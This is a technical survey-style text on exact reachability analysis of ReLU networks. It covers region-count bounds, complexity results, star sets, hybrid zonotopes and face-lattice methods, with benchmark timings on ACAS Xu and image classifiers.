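The constant T depends on the bounds in the last two assumptions. In the folding construction, the slope doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024 after ten layers, so any bound on the slope that covers this construction must grow exponentially with depth.

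Training can break the assumptions about slopes and biases. Hanin and Rolnick say there is no reason in principle why these bounds should hold throughout training, so they ran experiments. In a network with three layers of 32 neurons, their formula with T = 1 predicts about 96 regions along a line and 96²/2 = 4,608 in a plane. The counts started near these values and changed only by small factors during training, even when the network had to memorise random labels. Qi and colleagues listed all regions in a bounded domain and found that harder tasks can lead to markedly fewer regions. In their most extreme cases the network also failed to form useful decision boundaries, so a low count does not mean training went well.

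This theory does not cover convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights in many places, and it bounds only an average, so a particular network may have more regions. Hanin and Rolnick counted regions only along lines and in planes, so their experiments do not test whether the number grows like mᵈ for d above 2. The constant T also matters more as d grows, because the bound contains Tᵈ. With five inputs, raising T from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by 100,000. Even the favourable value T = 1 gives a bound of 300⁵/120, about 20 billion regions, for a network the size of ACAS Xu.

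### Deciding whether an output is reachable

Even without listing every region, there is probably no fast algorithm that can always decide whether some input in a given set produces an output in another given set. Katz and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe both sets. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also reduces to it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

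Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the original proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a suitable input and running the network on it, but they did not show that if such an input exists, there is one with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is affine, and a linear program can check in polynomial time whether a suitable input exists. It follows that if there is a suitable input, there is one with few enough digits, and that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLUs.

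The other half of the proof shows that a fast algorithm for reachability would also solve 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. For a formula with p variables, a compact version of the reduction builds a network with inputs x₁ to xₚ, each between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its single hidden layer contains:

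- two neurons for each variable, ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) and ReLU(0.5 − xᵢ), whose sum is 0.5 if xᵢ is 0 or 1 and smaller in between;
- one neuron for each clause, which for the clause above is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). If all variables are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.

The output y is the sum of all variable neurons minus the sum of all clause neurons. It is at most p/2, and it equals p/2 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. So the output p/2 is reachable if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula.

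This network has one hidden layer and one output, and Sälzer and Lange state that the problem is NP-hard even under these restrictions. The neuron-by-neuron procedure would be slow on it because the hyperplanes xᵢ = 0.5 alone cut the input box into 2ᵖ smaller boxes, one for each assignment, so listing the regions amounts to trying every assignment.

### Counting the regions

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem rather than deciding whether one exists.

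The formula for r(n, d) is easy to evaluate, but it is exact only for hyperplanes in general position, and the hard cases are the special positions. For example, a graph with vertices numbered 1 to d defines a network with one neuron ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) for each edge between vertices i and j, where i < j. Each region fixes which of the two coordinates is larger for every edge, and so gives each edge a direction. These directions cannot form a cycle, since x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ is a contradiction. The regions therefore correspond to the ways of directing all edges without creating a cycle, and counting those is #P-complete. A triangle has eight ways to direct its edges, two of which are cycles, so its network has six regions, whereas three planes in general position would create eight.

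Stargalla and colleagues also show that the literature uses at least six different definitions of a linear region. Their small example, a network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), has seven activation regions, only five of which have any area. The remaining definitions depend only on the function the network computes, not on its neurons, and they give three or four regions. Exact methods that cut a region only where both sides have volume, such as that of Yang and colleagues, would produce five pieces here.

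The #P-hardness result holds for all six definitions. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, for networks with three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to approximate the count within an exponentially large factor. They prove this only for the four definitions based on the function the network computes, so it does not apply to the activation regions that exact methods list. Activation regions can be counted with modest memory by checking each of the 2ᵐ patterns with linear programs.

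These hardness results all depend on unproven conjectures, such as P ≠ NP, but the exponential length of the list does not. If a network has 2ᵖ regions, a method that writes them all down needs at least 2ᵖ steps, even if 3SAT has a fast algorithm.

### Counts on actual networks

Measured counts are far lower than any of these bounds. Tran and colleagues found 16 to 345 polytopes for Properties 3 and 4 of ACAS Xu in 2019, whereas the product bound is about 10³⁸. They deleted subsets, so their figures may somewhat undercount the regions.

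Yang and colleagues report larger numbers for a set of small benchmark networks with two or three inputs. N2 to N4 were trained to approximate analytical functions, while N11 to N14 represent a controller and the system it controls, unrolled over several time steps. The last column gives mᵈ/d! for comparison.

| Network | Inputs | Layers | ReLU neurons | Output pieces | mᵈ/d! |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
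| N2 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 16,760 | 125,000 |
| N3 | 2 | 1 | 500 | 4,339 | 125,000 |
| N4 | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 192,709 | 500,000 |
| N11 | 3 | 9 | 1,427 | 25,312 | 4.8 × 10⁸ |
| N12 | 3 | 14 | 2,292 | 25,312 | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| N13 | 3 | 19 | 3,057 | 462,833 | 4.8 × 10⁹ |
| N14 | 3 | 24 | 3,822 | 236,062 | 9.3 × 10⁹ |

The counts for N2, N3 and N4 overstate the number of regions. Yang and colleagues first divided the input set of each network into 1,024 equal parts to create work for several processors, so a region that extends over several parts is counted once for each. Even if no neuron had split any of these parts, the count would have been 1,024, almost a quarter of the 4,339 reported for N3.

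In this table, a network's size is a poor predictor of its number of pieces. N2 and N3 have the same architecture, but N2 has almost four times as many pieces. N12 has 865 more neurons than N11 but the same number of pieces, and N14 is larger than N13 but has about half as many. The gap between the number of pieces and mᵈ/d! is also much wider for the deep networks than for N2 to N4. This gap is weak evidence about the theory of Hanin and Rolnick, though, because unrolling a controller repeats its weights, and their theorem does not cover repeated weights.

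### Input dimension and the size of the input set

A neuron adds regions only if its pre-activation changes sign somewhere in the input set. If only 10 of the 50 neurons in the first layer of an ACAS Xu network change sign, the bound for that layer drops from 2,369,936 to r(10, 5) = 638. A small input box meets few of the hyperplanes, and a small enough box usually lies inside a single region. This probably explains the low counts on Properties 3 and 4, which have small boxes. Yang and colleagues attribute their long running time on Property 1 to the many regions in its much larger input range.

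The higher the dimension d of the input set, the faster the number of regions grows with the set's size. If regions are spread evenly, doubling every side of a box multiplies their number by 2ᵈ, which is 4 for two inputs and 32 for five. Only directions in which the set extends count towards d. The input set of Property 4 is four-dimensional, so the first-layer bound is only 251,176. A plane through the 784-dimensional space of 28 by 28 images likewise meets at most as many regions as a network with two inputs could have.

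If all 784 pixels may vary, a layer of 50 neurons has fewer neurons than inputs, so the bound is the full 2⁵⁰ regions. Exact analysis of such a network is practical only if the set of images is small enough that few neurons change sign. If u neurons in the whole network change sign, there are at most 2ᵘ regions.

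## Star sets and other descriptions by constraints

The time an exact method needs for each activation region depends on how it stores polytopes. Applying an affine map is slow when the polytope is stored as a plain list of inequalities. A star set also uses inequalities, but stores the affine map separately.

### Why inequalities alone are slow

Suppose a program stores a polytope as Cx ≤ d, and the next layer computes y = Wx + b. If W is square and invertible, substituting x = W⁻¹(y − b) gives the new inequalities directly:

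CW⁻¹y ≤ d + CW⁻¹b.

When the map loses dimensions, as it does whenever an inactive neuron is set to zero, the program has to eliminate variables from the list of inequalities. The standard procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, drops x₁ by combining every inequality that bounds it from above with every inequality that bounds it from below. Ten upper and ten lower bounds become 100 inequalities in the remaining variables. If half of these bound x₂ from above and half from below, dropping x₂ leaves 2,500. Most of them are usually redundant, but identifying which ones can require solving an LP for each.

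Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) note in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* that nobody knows an efficient way to apply a general affine map to a high-dimensional polytope in H-representation. The alternative, converting to vertices and back, is also slow.

### The star set

A star set consists of

- a centre c,
- basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, which form the columns of a matrix V,
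- linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α₁ to αₘ.

A star set with centre c and basis matrix V contains every point x = c + Vα whose coefficients α satisfy a given set of inequalities. Any polytope is a star set with its centre at the origin, the identity matrix as its basis and its own inequalities as the constraints. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took this representation from earlier work on linear systems and applied it to ReLU networks in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

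A star passes through the network by the same rules as the regions of Yang and colleagues, with V and c in place of their M and d. An affine map therefore changes only the centre and the basis. A split at neuron i makes two copies of the star and adds one inequality to each. The neuron's pre-activation is cᵢ + Vᵢα, where Vᵢ is row i of V, so one copy gets cᵢ + Vᵢα ≥ 0 and the other gets the opposite inequality. When V starts as the identity matrix, α is the original input and the inequalities describe the activation region, which the two methods store differently.

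In the earlier example with the V-shaped band, the square starts with four inequalities, −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. The star for the upper right region ends up with c = (0, 0), a basis matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and two more inequalities, α₁ ≥ 0 and α₂ ≥ 0. To look for outputs with |y₁| ≤ 0.25 and y₂ ≥ 1.5, the program adds −0.25 ≤ α₁ ≤ 0.25 and α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.5. Solving one LP then shows that no coefficients satisfy all of these inequalities.

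A star in an ACAS Xu network has five coefficients. Passing it from one layer of 50 neurons to the next means multiplying a 50 by 50 matrix by the centre and the five basis vectors. This takes 15,000 multiplications, regardless of the number of inequalities. The box contributes 10 inequalities and each of the 300 neurons adds at most one, so a star never has more than 310.

The coefficients also determine the inputs, so a program can find all inputs that cause a violation, as it can with pulled-back regions. Tran and colleagues tested this on one ACAS Xu network with a made-up requirement that the network violates. Of the 421 stars in the output set, 60 reached the unsafe outputs, and the program took 0.99 seconds to construct the full set of violating inputs.

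### The cost of a split test

Deciding whether to split a star takes longer than splitting it. The program has to minimise and maximise cᵢ + Vᵢα under Cα ≤ d, which takes up to two LPs for every neuron and every star that reaches it.

A path from the input set to one output piece of an ACAS Xu network passes through 300 neurons, so it needs at most 600 LPs. Property 9, another of the ten ACAS Xu properties, produces 338,600 paths on the one network it applies to. Computed separately, these would need up to 203 million LPs, but the actual number is lower because paths share their early steps.

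As in the polytope version, Tran and colleagues compute each neuron's range only once, when a star enters the layer. Their pseudocode then splits every intermediate star at each neuron whose range includes both positive and negative values. In the band example, it would split the right half of the square again at the second neuron, although that neuron's pre-activation, −x₁, is never positive there. The result is still exact, but the procedure can create pieces that are empty or have no volume.

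### Timings on ACAS Xu

Tran and colleagues compared star sets with Reluplex and with their group's earlier polytope method on 17 safe cases from Properties 1 to 3. The star and polytope methods each used 90 cores of a cloud machine. Times are in seconds, and the polytope method had a one-hour time limit.

| Property | Network | Reluplex | Polytopes | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N1,1 | 5,986 | over 3,600 | 1,481 |
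| 2 | N2,3 | 1,014 | over 3,600 | 36 |
| 2 | N5,1 | 1,097 | over 3,600 | 18 |
| 3 | N2,8 | 653 | 1,153 | 31 |
| 3 | N3,7 | 357 | 1,116 | 14 |
| 3 | N5,7 | 42 | 275 | 7.7 |

Over all 17 cases, the star method was on average 18.9 times faster than Reluplex, but it used multiple cores, while Reluplex does not run in parallel. On a single core, the star method took 790 seconds for Property 3 on N2,8, somewhat longer than Reluplex, so much of the average speedup comes from the extra cores.

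The comparison with polytopes is fairer because both methods had the same cores and split the set neuron by neuron. The paper reports that star sets were more than 70 times faster on average, which is a lower bound because the polytope method ran out of time in seven cases. In the ten cases it finished, star sets were 36 to 80 times faster, with an average of about 50. Most of that gain probably comes from the representation.

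Star sets can also be used to over-approximate the reachable set without ever splitting the set. If a neuron's pre-activation x ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the program adds a coefficient y for the neuron's output, with the inequalities y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l). These describe the triangle around the two straight pieces of the ReLU graph. On one core, this method proved 14 of the 17 cases safe, and no case took longer than 14 seconds.

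### Images and other kinds of input

Networks that classify images are much harder for the exact method. Tran and colleagues tested five networks on a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit and let every pixel vary by up to δ. For a network with 140 neurons, the exact method proved that the classification stays the same up to δ = 0.0058, and the best over-approximation proved this up to 0.0048. Above 0.0058 the exact method ran out of memory. On the other four networks, which had 250 to 4,000 neurons, it exceeded the one-hour limit.

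ImageStars are star sets whose centre and basis vectors are images. A convolution is applied to each of these images, with the bias added only to the centre, so an existing convolution library can do the computation. Average pooling works the same way but has no bias. Max pooling may require splitting the star. In an example from *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, a pixel with value 4 + α, where α runs from −2 to 2, shares a pool with a pixel fixed at 3. The first pixel is the maximum if α ≥ −1 and the second if α ≤ −1, so the star splits at α = −1.

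The split tests are a bigger problem here than in ACAS Xu because a layer has many more entries. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* estimates that computing exact ranges for a 224 by 224 by 32 layer would take about 10 hours at 0.01 seconds per LP, so the program first computes rough ranges from the smallest and largest value of each coefficient. It then uses LPs only for the entries that these ranges leave undecided.

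With this filter, the exact method handled two large image classifiers, VGG16 and VGG19, but on a tiny line segment of inputs described by a single coefficient. Each input was a photograph of a bell pepper plus l + δ times a fixed adversarial disturbance, with l constant and δ between 0 and at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. VGG16 took 63 to 68 seconds in each of its 12 runs, only a few seconds more than the over-approximation. VGG19 took 67 to 1,770 seconds. In four of the 12 VGG19 runs, the exact method proved that the set contains misclassified images, including one that VGG19 labels as a strawberry, while the over-approximation could not decide.

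Even when the input set was a line, doubling the range of δ, with l at 50% of the disturbance, raised the running time of the exact analysis of VGG19 from 234 to 1,770 seconds. Memory also limits the analysis. The first layer of VGG19 produces 224 × 224 × 64 numbers, about 26 MB in double precision. A star with one basis image needs twice that, so a thousand such stars would need 51 GB if each had its own copy. If 100 pixels could vary independently, a single star would need 2.6 GB. The ImageStar paper concludes that all methods, including its own, scale to large networks only for small input sets.

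The NNV toolbox implements these methods. *NNV3* (2026) describes its current version, which extends the template of centre, basis and constraints to videos and other volumes (VolumeStar), graph neural networks (GraphStar) and uncertain weights (ModelStar). If the inputs and the weights of a layer both vary, the output contains products of their coefficients, which a star cannot represent exactly. This version also adds a probabilistic mode.

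NNV still offers an exact mode. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV starts with either the exact method or one of the over-approximations, depending on the size of the network and the input.

Some applications of star sets would gain little from exactness. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses a star-based solver to find sensitive pixels that can change without making a particular wrong class, such as a different traffic sign, score higher than the right one. It reduces the output set to one interval per class and requires the intervals for the right and wrong classes not to overlap. This discards most of the information about the set's shape. If two scores always rise and fall together, their intervals can overlap even though one score is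 always higher.

### Cutting the number of linear programs

Bak and colleagues kept the star sets and the splitting procedure in their program, nnenum, but made several changes to solve fewer LPs.

First, nnenum changes the order of the work. The original method passes all stars through one layer before starting the next, but nnenum follows one star to the output before processing the others. The recursive procedure of Preto and Finger does the same. This depth-first search finds violations sooner and keeps fewer stars in memory.

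The baseline split test copies the star twice, adds the inequality for one sign to each copy, and checks whether each copy is empty. Computing the neuron's smallest and largest values directly avoids the copying but still takes two LPs. One LP is usually enough if the program also stores a point of the star. If the neuron's pre-activation is negative at that point, the program only needs to compute the largest value. The neuron splits the star if that value is above zero and is inactive otherwise. If the pre-activation is positive at the point, the program only needs the smallest value, and the neuron splits the star if that value is below zero. The program needs both LPs only if the pre-activation at the point is exactly zero.

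The main saving comes from a zonotope that the program carries along with each star. A zonotope is the affine image of a box. This one has the same centre and basis as the star, but each coefficient αⱼ only has to lie between fixed limits lⱼ and uⱼ. It contains the star because it ignores the inequalities added by splits. To find the largest value of neuron i over the zonotope, the program sets each coefficient to whichever limit gives the larger term:

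cᵢ + max(Vᵢ₁l₁, Vᵢ₁u₁) + … + max(Vᵢₘlₘ, Vᵢₘuₘ).

The program computes the smallest value in the same way. If the smallest and largest values have the same sign, the neuron doesn't split the star, and the program doesn't need an LP. If the signs differ, it then uses the stored point and the LPs.

The zonotope gets less useful as splits accumulate, because the star shrinks while the box stays the same size. In the band example, the right half of the square has the extra inequality α₁ ≥ 0. The second neuron's pre-activation is −α₁, which ranges from −1 to 1 over the original box, so its sign can't be determined from the zonotope. If the program shrinks the box to 0 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1, the range becomes −1 to 0 and the neuron is inactive.

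Bak and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the box. The simpler one considers only the newest inequality and needs no LP. The other solves two LPs per coefficient to find the smallest box containing every point that satisfies all the inequalities. For example, if the box is the square 0 ≤ α₁, α₂ ≤ 1, neither α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 nor α₂ ≤ α₁ shrinks it alone, but together they imply α₂ ≤ 0.5, which only the LP method finds.

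Another change is to bound all of a layer's neurons right after the affine map. A neuron with a fixed sign on a star has the same sign on every part of that star, so the program doesn't have to test it again after each split.

The experiments covered 180 cases, Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of ten minutes per case on a laptop. Bak and colleagues added the changes in this order:

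| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Depth-first search | about 120 cases solved, up from about 90 |
| Smallest and largest value instead of two emptiness tests | faster |
| One stored point per star | generally faster again |
| Zonotope as well as the stored point | about 145 cases solved |
| Bounds for the whole layer at once | slightly faster |
| Shrinking the box | fastest with the simple version |
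| Twelve parallel threads | all 180 cases solved |

Depth-first search saves time mainly in unsafe cases, where the program can stop at the first violation. Safe cases took about the same time in either search order, and depth-first search would also not speed up a program that has to compute the whole reachable set. Solving fewer LPs helps in both situations.

On Property 9, nnenum was about 150 times faster than NNV. Both programs explored the same 338,600 paths, so nnenum was faster only because it spent less time on each path. One program is written in Matlab and the other in Python, so the speedup does not isolate the effect of solving fewer LPs. Bak and colleagues could also analyse image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, but only when the perturbations were small enough. They consider path enumeration the wrong approach for such networks because the number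 of paths soon becomes too large.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A program can avoid the list of pieces altogether by describing the whole union with one formula. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

x = c + Gξ + Hβ,

where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, every entry of β is either −1 or 1, and ξ and β satisfy a system of linear equations. For a fixed β, these points form a single polytope, which may be empty. With p binary variables in β, the formula therefore describes a union of up to 2ᵖ polytopes.

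*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) uses one binary variable per neuron. Between −a and a, the graph of the ReLU function consists of a flat segment and a rising one, which are neighbouring sides of the parallelogram with corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a). One shifted copy of this parallelogram meets the original only along the flat side, and another only along the rising side. The binary variable selects one of the copies, and the intersection of that copy with the original is exactly one segment of the graph.

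The description grows only linearly with the network. According to *zonoLAB* (2023), which presents a Matlab toolbox for these sets, a network with N ReLU neurons and a k-dimensional input box needs k + 4N continuous variables, N binary variables and 3N equations. An ACAS Xu network therefore needs 1,205 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 900 equations, however many regions it has. The description of the network can be reused for a new input set by intersecting the two.

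However, the formula does not show which combinations of binary values are possible. Ortiz and colleagues built it for a network with two inputs and 40 hidden neurons. Only 829 of the 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) combinations satisfied the equations, each corresponding to one activation pattern. To bound an output or look for an unsafe one, a program has to solve a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be integers. A MILP solver also branches on the binary variables, and in the worst case it examines exponentially many combinations. It can sometimes rule out many of them at once, which a method that lists every region cannot do.

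Querying the set now takes exponential time, instead of building it. A better encoding is unlikely to change this. A program can build the formula in polynomial time, so if it could also test the formula for unsafe outputs in polynomial time, it would solve the NP-complete reachability problem from the previous section just as fast.

Ortiz and colleagues also analysed a classifier that tells handwritten ones from sevens, letting all 784 pixels vary at once. They computed its exact output range and found that varying each pixel by about 0.3 standard deviations around the average image was enough to cause misclassifications. The exact computation was possible because the network has only ten hidden neurons and hence at most 1,024 activation patterns. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verification tool that includes hybrid zonotopes and reports that they currently scale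 only to small networks because the MILPs are so hard to solve.

Letting the binary variables take any value between −1 and 1 makes queries easier because the MILP becomes an LP, but the set becomes a convex over-approximation, which can be loose. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) constructs descriptions for which this relaxation is exactly the convex hull, the tightest convex over-approximation. These descriptions are longer. For a network with two inputs and 20 hidden neurons, the convex hull of the set of inputs whose output exceeds a threshold had 2,047 generators (the columns of G) and 1,792 constraints. The standard encoding of a network this size has 82 continuous variables, 20 binary variables and 60 equations.

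In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) instead reduce the number of binary variables. They study networks that feed their output back as the next input, and use a binary variable only for a neuron that may take both signs. Finding the exact ranges for a layer of n neurons would require solving 2n MILPs, so they compute looser bounds with CROWN, which is faster. The resulting set is still exact, because a bound that is too wide can add an unnecessary binary variable but no false outputs.

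Their method also lets the user limit the number of binary variables. It ranks the undecided neurons by the area of the triangle around their ReLU graph, which is −lu/2 for a pre-activation between l and u. It assigns binary variables to the neurons with the largest areas and uses the triangle for the others. Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger, and the set becomes exact once every undecided neuron has a binary variable. In Zhang and Xu's example of a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons, the computed set after a few time steps shrinks as they raise the limit.

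## Face lattices and facet-vertex tables

A star-set program finds the smallest and largest pre-activation of a neuron by solving linear programs. These linear programs are unnecessary if the vertices of the activation region are known, because an affine function on a polytope takes its smallest and largest values at vertices. For a region with five inputs and 32 vertices, evaluating the pre-activation at every vertex takes 160 multiplications. The neuron's hyperplane cuts the region if some of these values are positive and others are negative. Yang and colleagues based their 2020 method on this test.

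A list of vertices is not enough to cut a region efficiently, because the new vertices lie on edges and the list does not show which pairs of vertices form an edge. A program could try every pair with one vertex on each side of the hyperplane. This would still give the right set, but most of the new points would be superfluous. If a hyperplane cuts a five-dimensional box in half, there are 16 · 16 = 256 such pairs, which give 81 different points, and only 16 of those are vertices of the halves. The next cut would start from a list three times as long as necessary. The 2020 method avoids this by storing all the faces of each region, including its edges.

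### The faces of a tetrahedron

A face of a polytope is the part that lies on a supporting hyperplane, meaning one that touches the polytope and has all of it on one side. By convention, the polytope itself and the empty set also count as faces. A tetrahedron with vertices A, B, C and D has 15 non-empty faces:

- four vertices,
- six edges,
- four triangles, which are its facets,
- the tetrahedron itself.

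The face lattice is the set of all these faces, ordered by which face contains which. It is called a lattice because any two faces have a largest face contained in both and a smallest face that contains both. For example, the largest face contained in both edges AB and AC is the vertex A, and the smallest face that contains both is the triangle ABC. For the edges AB and CD, these are the empty face and the whole tetrahedron.

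A program only needs to store the links between faces whose dimensions differ by one. The tetrahedron has 12 links from edges to their ends, 12 from triangles to their edges, and four from the tetrahedron to its triangles. All other containments follow from these 28 links. For example, A belongs to the triangle ABC because A belongs to the edge AB, and AB belongs to ABC.

Only the vertices have coordinates. Yang and colleagues keep each region in the input space and store the affine function separately as M and d, so moving to the next layer changes M and d but not the lattice, even when an inactive neuron flattens the output piece.

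### Cutting a lattice

Let h(x) be the neuron's pre-activation, pulled back to the input space, so that its hyperplane consists of the points with h(x) = 0. Suppose for now that no vertex lies on it. The cut then goes as follows:

1. Evaluate h at every vertex and record its sign. If all signs agree, there is nothing to cut.
2. Find every edge that has a positive end v and a negative end w. It crosses the hyperplane at v + t(w − v), where t = h(v)/(h(v) − h(w)).
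3. Work upwards through the dimensions. If the hyperplane cuts a face, it also cuts every larger face that contains it.
4. Create one new face for each face that the hyperplane cuts, with one dimension less. An edge gives a new vertex, a polygon gives a new edge, and a three-dimensional face gives a new polygon.
5. Copy the containment. If the hyperplane cuts both F and G, and F contains G, then the new face from F contains the new face from G.
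6. Divide the lattice in two. Each side keeps the old faces that lie entirely on that side, its own part of every face that the hyperplane cuts, and all the new faces.

Step 3 finds every face that needs cutting. If a face has vertices on both sides of the hyperplane, a path along its edges leads from a positive vertex to a negative one, and some edge on that path must cross the hyperplane. Step 4 creates no duplicates, because two different faces can't have the same cross-section. The hyperplane passes through the interior of every face F it cuts, and any other face that contains an interior point of F contains all of F. If two faces had the same cross-section, each would contain the other, so they would be the same face.

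If a plane separates the vertex A of the tetrahedron from the other three, it cuts the edges AB, AC and AD, the three triangles that meet at A, and the tetrahedron itself. These seven faces give three new vertices, three new edges and one new triangle. The side with A is a smaller tetrahedron. The other side, a tetrahedron with its tip missing, has six vertices, nine edges and five facets.

The program evaluates h once per vertex and then goes through the list of faces and links. None of these steps involves optimisation, but cutting a region takes longer when its lattice has more faces.

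### A square cut by a line

The unit square has the vertices A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1) and D = (0, 1). Suppose a neuron's hyperplane is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, so h(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. The values of h at A, B, C and D are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so h is positive only at C.

| Face | Signs of its vertices | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | − | stay on the negative side |
| C | + | stays on the positive side |
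| AB, AD | −, − | stay on the negative side |
| BC | −, + | splits at the new vertex E = (1, 0.5) |
| CD | +, − | splits at the new vertex F = (0.5, 1) |
| the square | −, −, +, − | splits along the new edge EF |

On BC, the formula gives t = −0.5/(−0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, so E is the midpoint of BC. The same calculation on CD gives F. The new edge EF comes from the square, and it contains E and F because the square contains BC and CD.

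The positive side is the triangle with vertices C, E and F. Its seven faces are the three vertices, the three edges and the triangle itself. The negative side is the pentagon with vertices A, B, E, F and D, which has 11 faces, while the original square had nine. The edge EF and its two endpoints now belong to both lattices because the two regions share that boundary.

The neuron is active on the triangle and inactive on the pentagon.

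### Vertices that lie on the hyperplane

Now let the line be x₁ + x₂ = 1, which contains the diagonal BD of the square. The values of h at A, B, C and D are −1, 0, 1 and 0. No edge has one positive end and one negative end, so step 2 finds nothing, even though the line cuts the square in two.

The remedy is to use the vertex signs for every face, not only for edges. The hyperplane properly cuts a face if that face has at least one positive and one negative vertex. A program can check this by passing the signs upwards along the links. In this example, only the square has both signs, so the cut creates one new face, the edge BD. Its ends are existing vertices that lie on the line and belong to both sides. The result is two triangles with seven faces each.

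In higher dimensions, an entire edge or larger face may lie on the hyperplane. Such a face also goes to both sides unchanged, and the program links it to the new faces it bounds.

A hyperplane that only touches the region does not split it, even if it contains a whole facet. For example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 touches the square at C and leaves it undivided.

Floating-point arithmetic makes these cases harder to identify. A value that should be zero may come out as 10⁻¹⁷ or −10⁻¹⁷, and the program then treats a vertex on the hyperplane as slightly to one side. It may create a second vertex almost on top of the first, or a region with almost no volume. Rounding may even produce signs that no hyperplane could produce, such as alternating signs around a square. Treating small values as zero reduces the problem but adds a tolerance, so the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact.

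### The size of a lattice

Each non-empty face of a d-dimensional box is defined by fixing each coordinate at its lower limit, fixing it at its upper limit, or letting it vary. The box therefore has 3ᵈ non-empty faces, of which 2ᵈ are vertices. A five-dimensional box has 32 vertices, 80 edges, 80 two-dimensional faces, 40 three-dimensional faces and 10 facets, which makes 243 faces with the box itself. Each face of dimension k contains 2k faces of dimension k − 1, which gives 2d · 3ᵈ⁻¹ links, or 810 for the five-dimensional box.

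| Inputs d | Facets | Vertices | Non-empty faces | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 | 810 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 393,660 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | about 46 billion |

A star set needs only 2d inequalities to describe a d-dimensional starting box, whereas a face lattice stores every face of the box. The lattice suits ACAS Xu, where every region has at most five dimensions, but it could not store even the starting box for a 28 by 28 image in which all pixels vary. It can handle a two-dimensional slice through that image space, because each region is then a polygon.

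These figures are for the uncut box, and cuts change the number of faces. Cutting a five-dimensional box in half produces two boxes with 243 faces each. Cutting off a corner produces a small simplex, the five-dimensional counterpart of a tetrahedron, with six vertices and 63 faces. The rest of the box has 36 vertices and 273 faces.

Repeated cuts can produce very complicated regions. A five-dimensional polytope with n facets can have up to (n − 3)(n − 4) vertices. An ACAS Xu region could in principle have 310 facets, 10 from the input box and one from each of the 300 neurons, which would allow 93,942 vertices. Typical regions should be much simpler. In five dimensions, 2⁵ = 32 regions meet at each point where five hyperplanes in general position cross, and a large number of hyperplanes creates almost as many crossing points as regions. The average region created by a wide first layer therefore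 has about 32 vertices, no more than the original box.

### The facet-vertex incidence matrix

Much of the lattice is redundant, because the facets and vertices determine all the faces in between. Yang, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence*, replaced the lattice with a smaller table. The facet-vertex incidence matrix has one row for each facet and one column for each vertex. An entry is 1 if the vertex lies on the facet and 0 otherwise. For the unit square:

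| Facet | A (0, 0) | B (1, 0) | C (1, 1) | D (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| top | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A five-dimensional box needs a 10-by-32 table, which fits in 40 bytes at one bit per entry. A ten-dimensional box needs a 20-by-1,024 table, or 2,560 bytes, whereas its lattice has almost 400,000 links. The vertex coordinates take up extra space in both cases. The table still grows exponentially with d, because it has a column for every vertex.

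To cut a region, the program needs its edges, which it can recover from the table. Every face smaller than the whole polytope is the intersection of the facets that contain it. The smallest face containing two vertices is therefore the intersection of all the facets that contain both. The two vertices form an edge if no third vertex lies on all of those facets. In the square, A and B share the bottom facet, and no other vertex lies on it, so AB is an edge. A and C share no facet, so the smallest face containing both is the whole square, and AC is not an edge.

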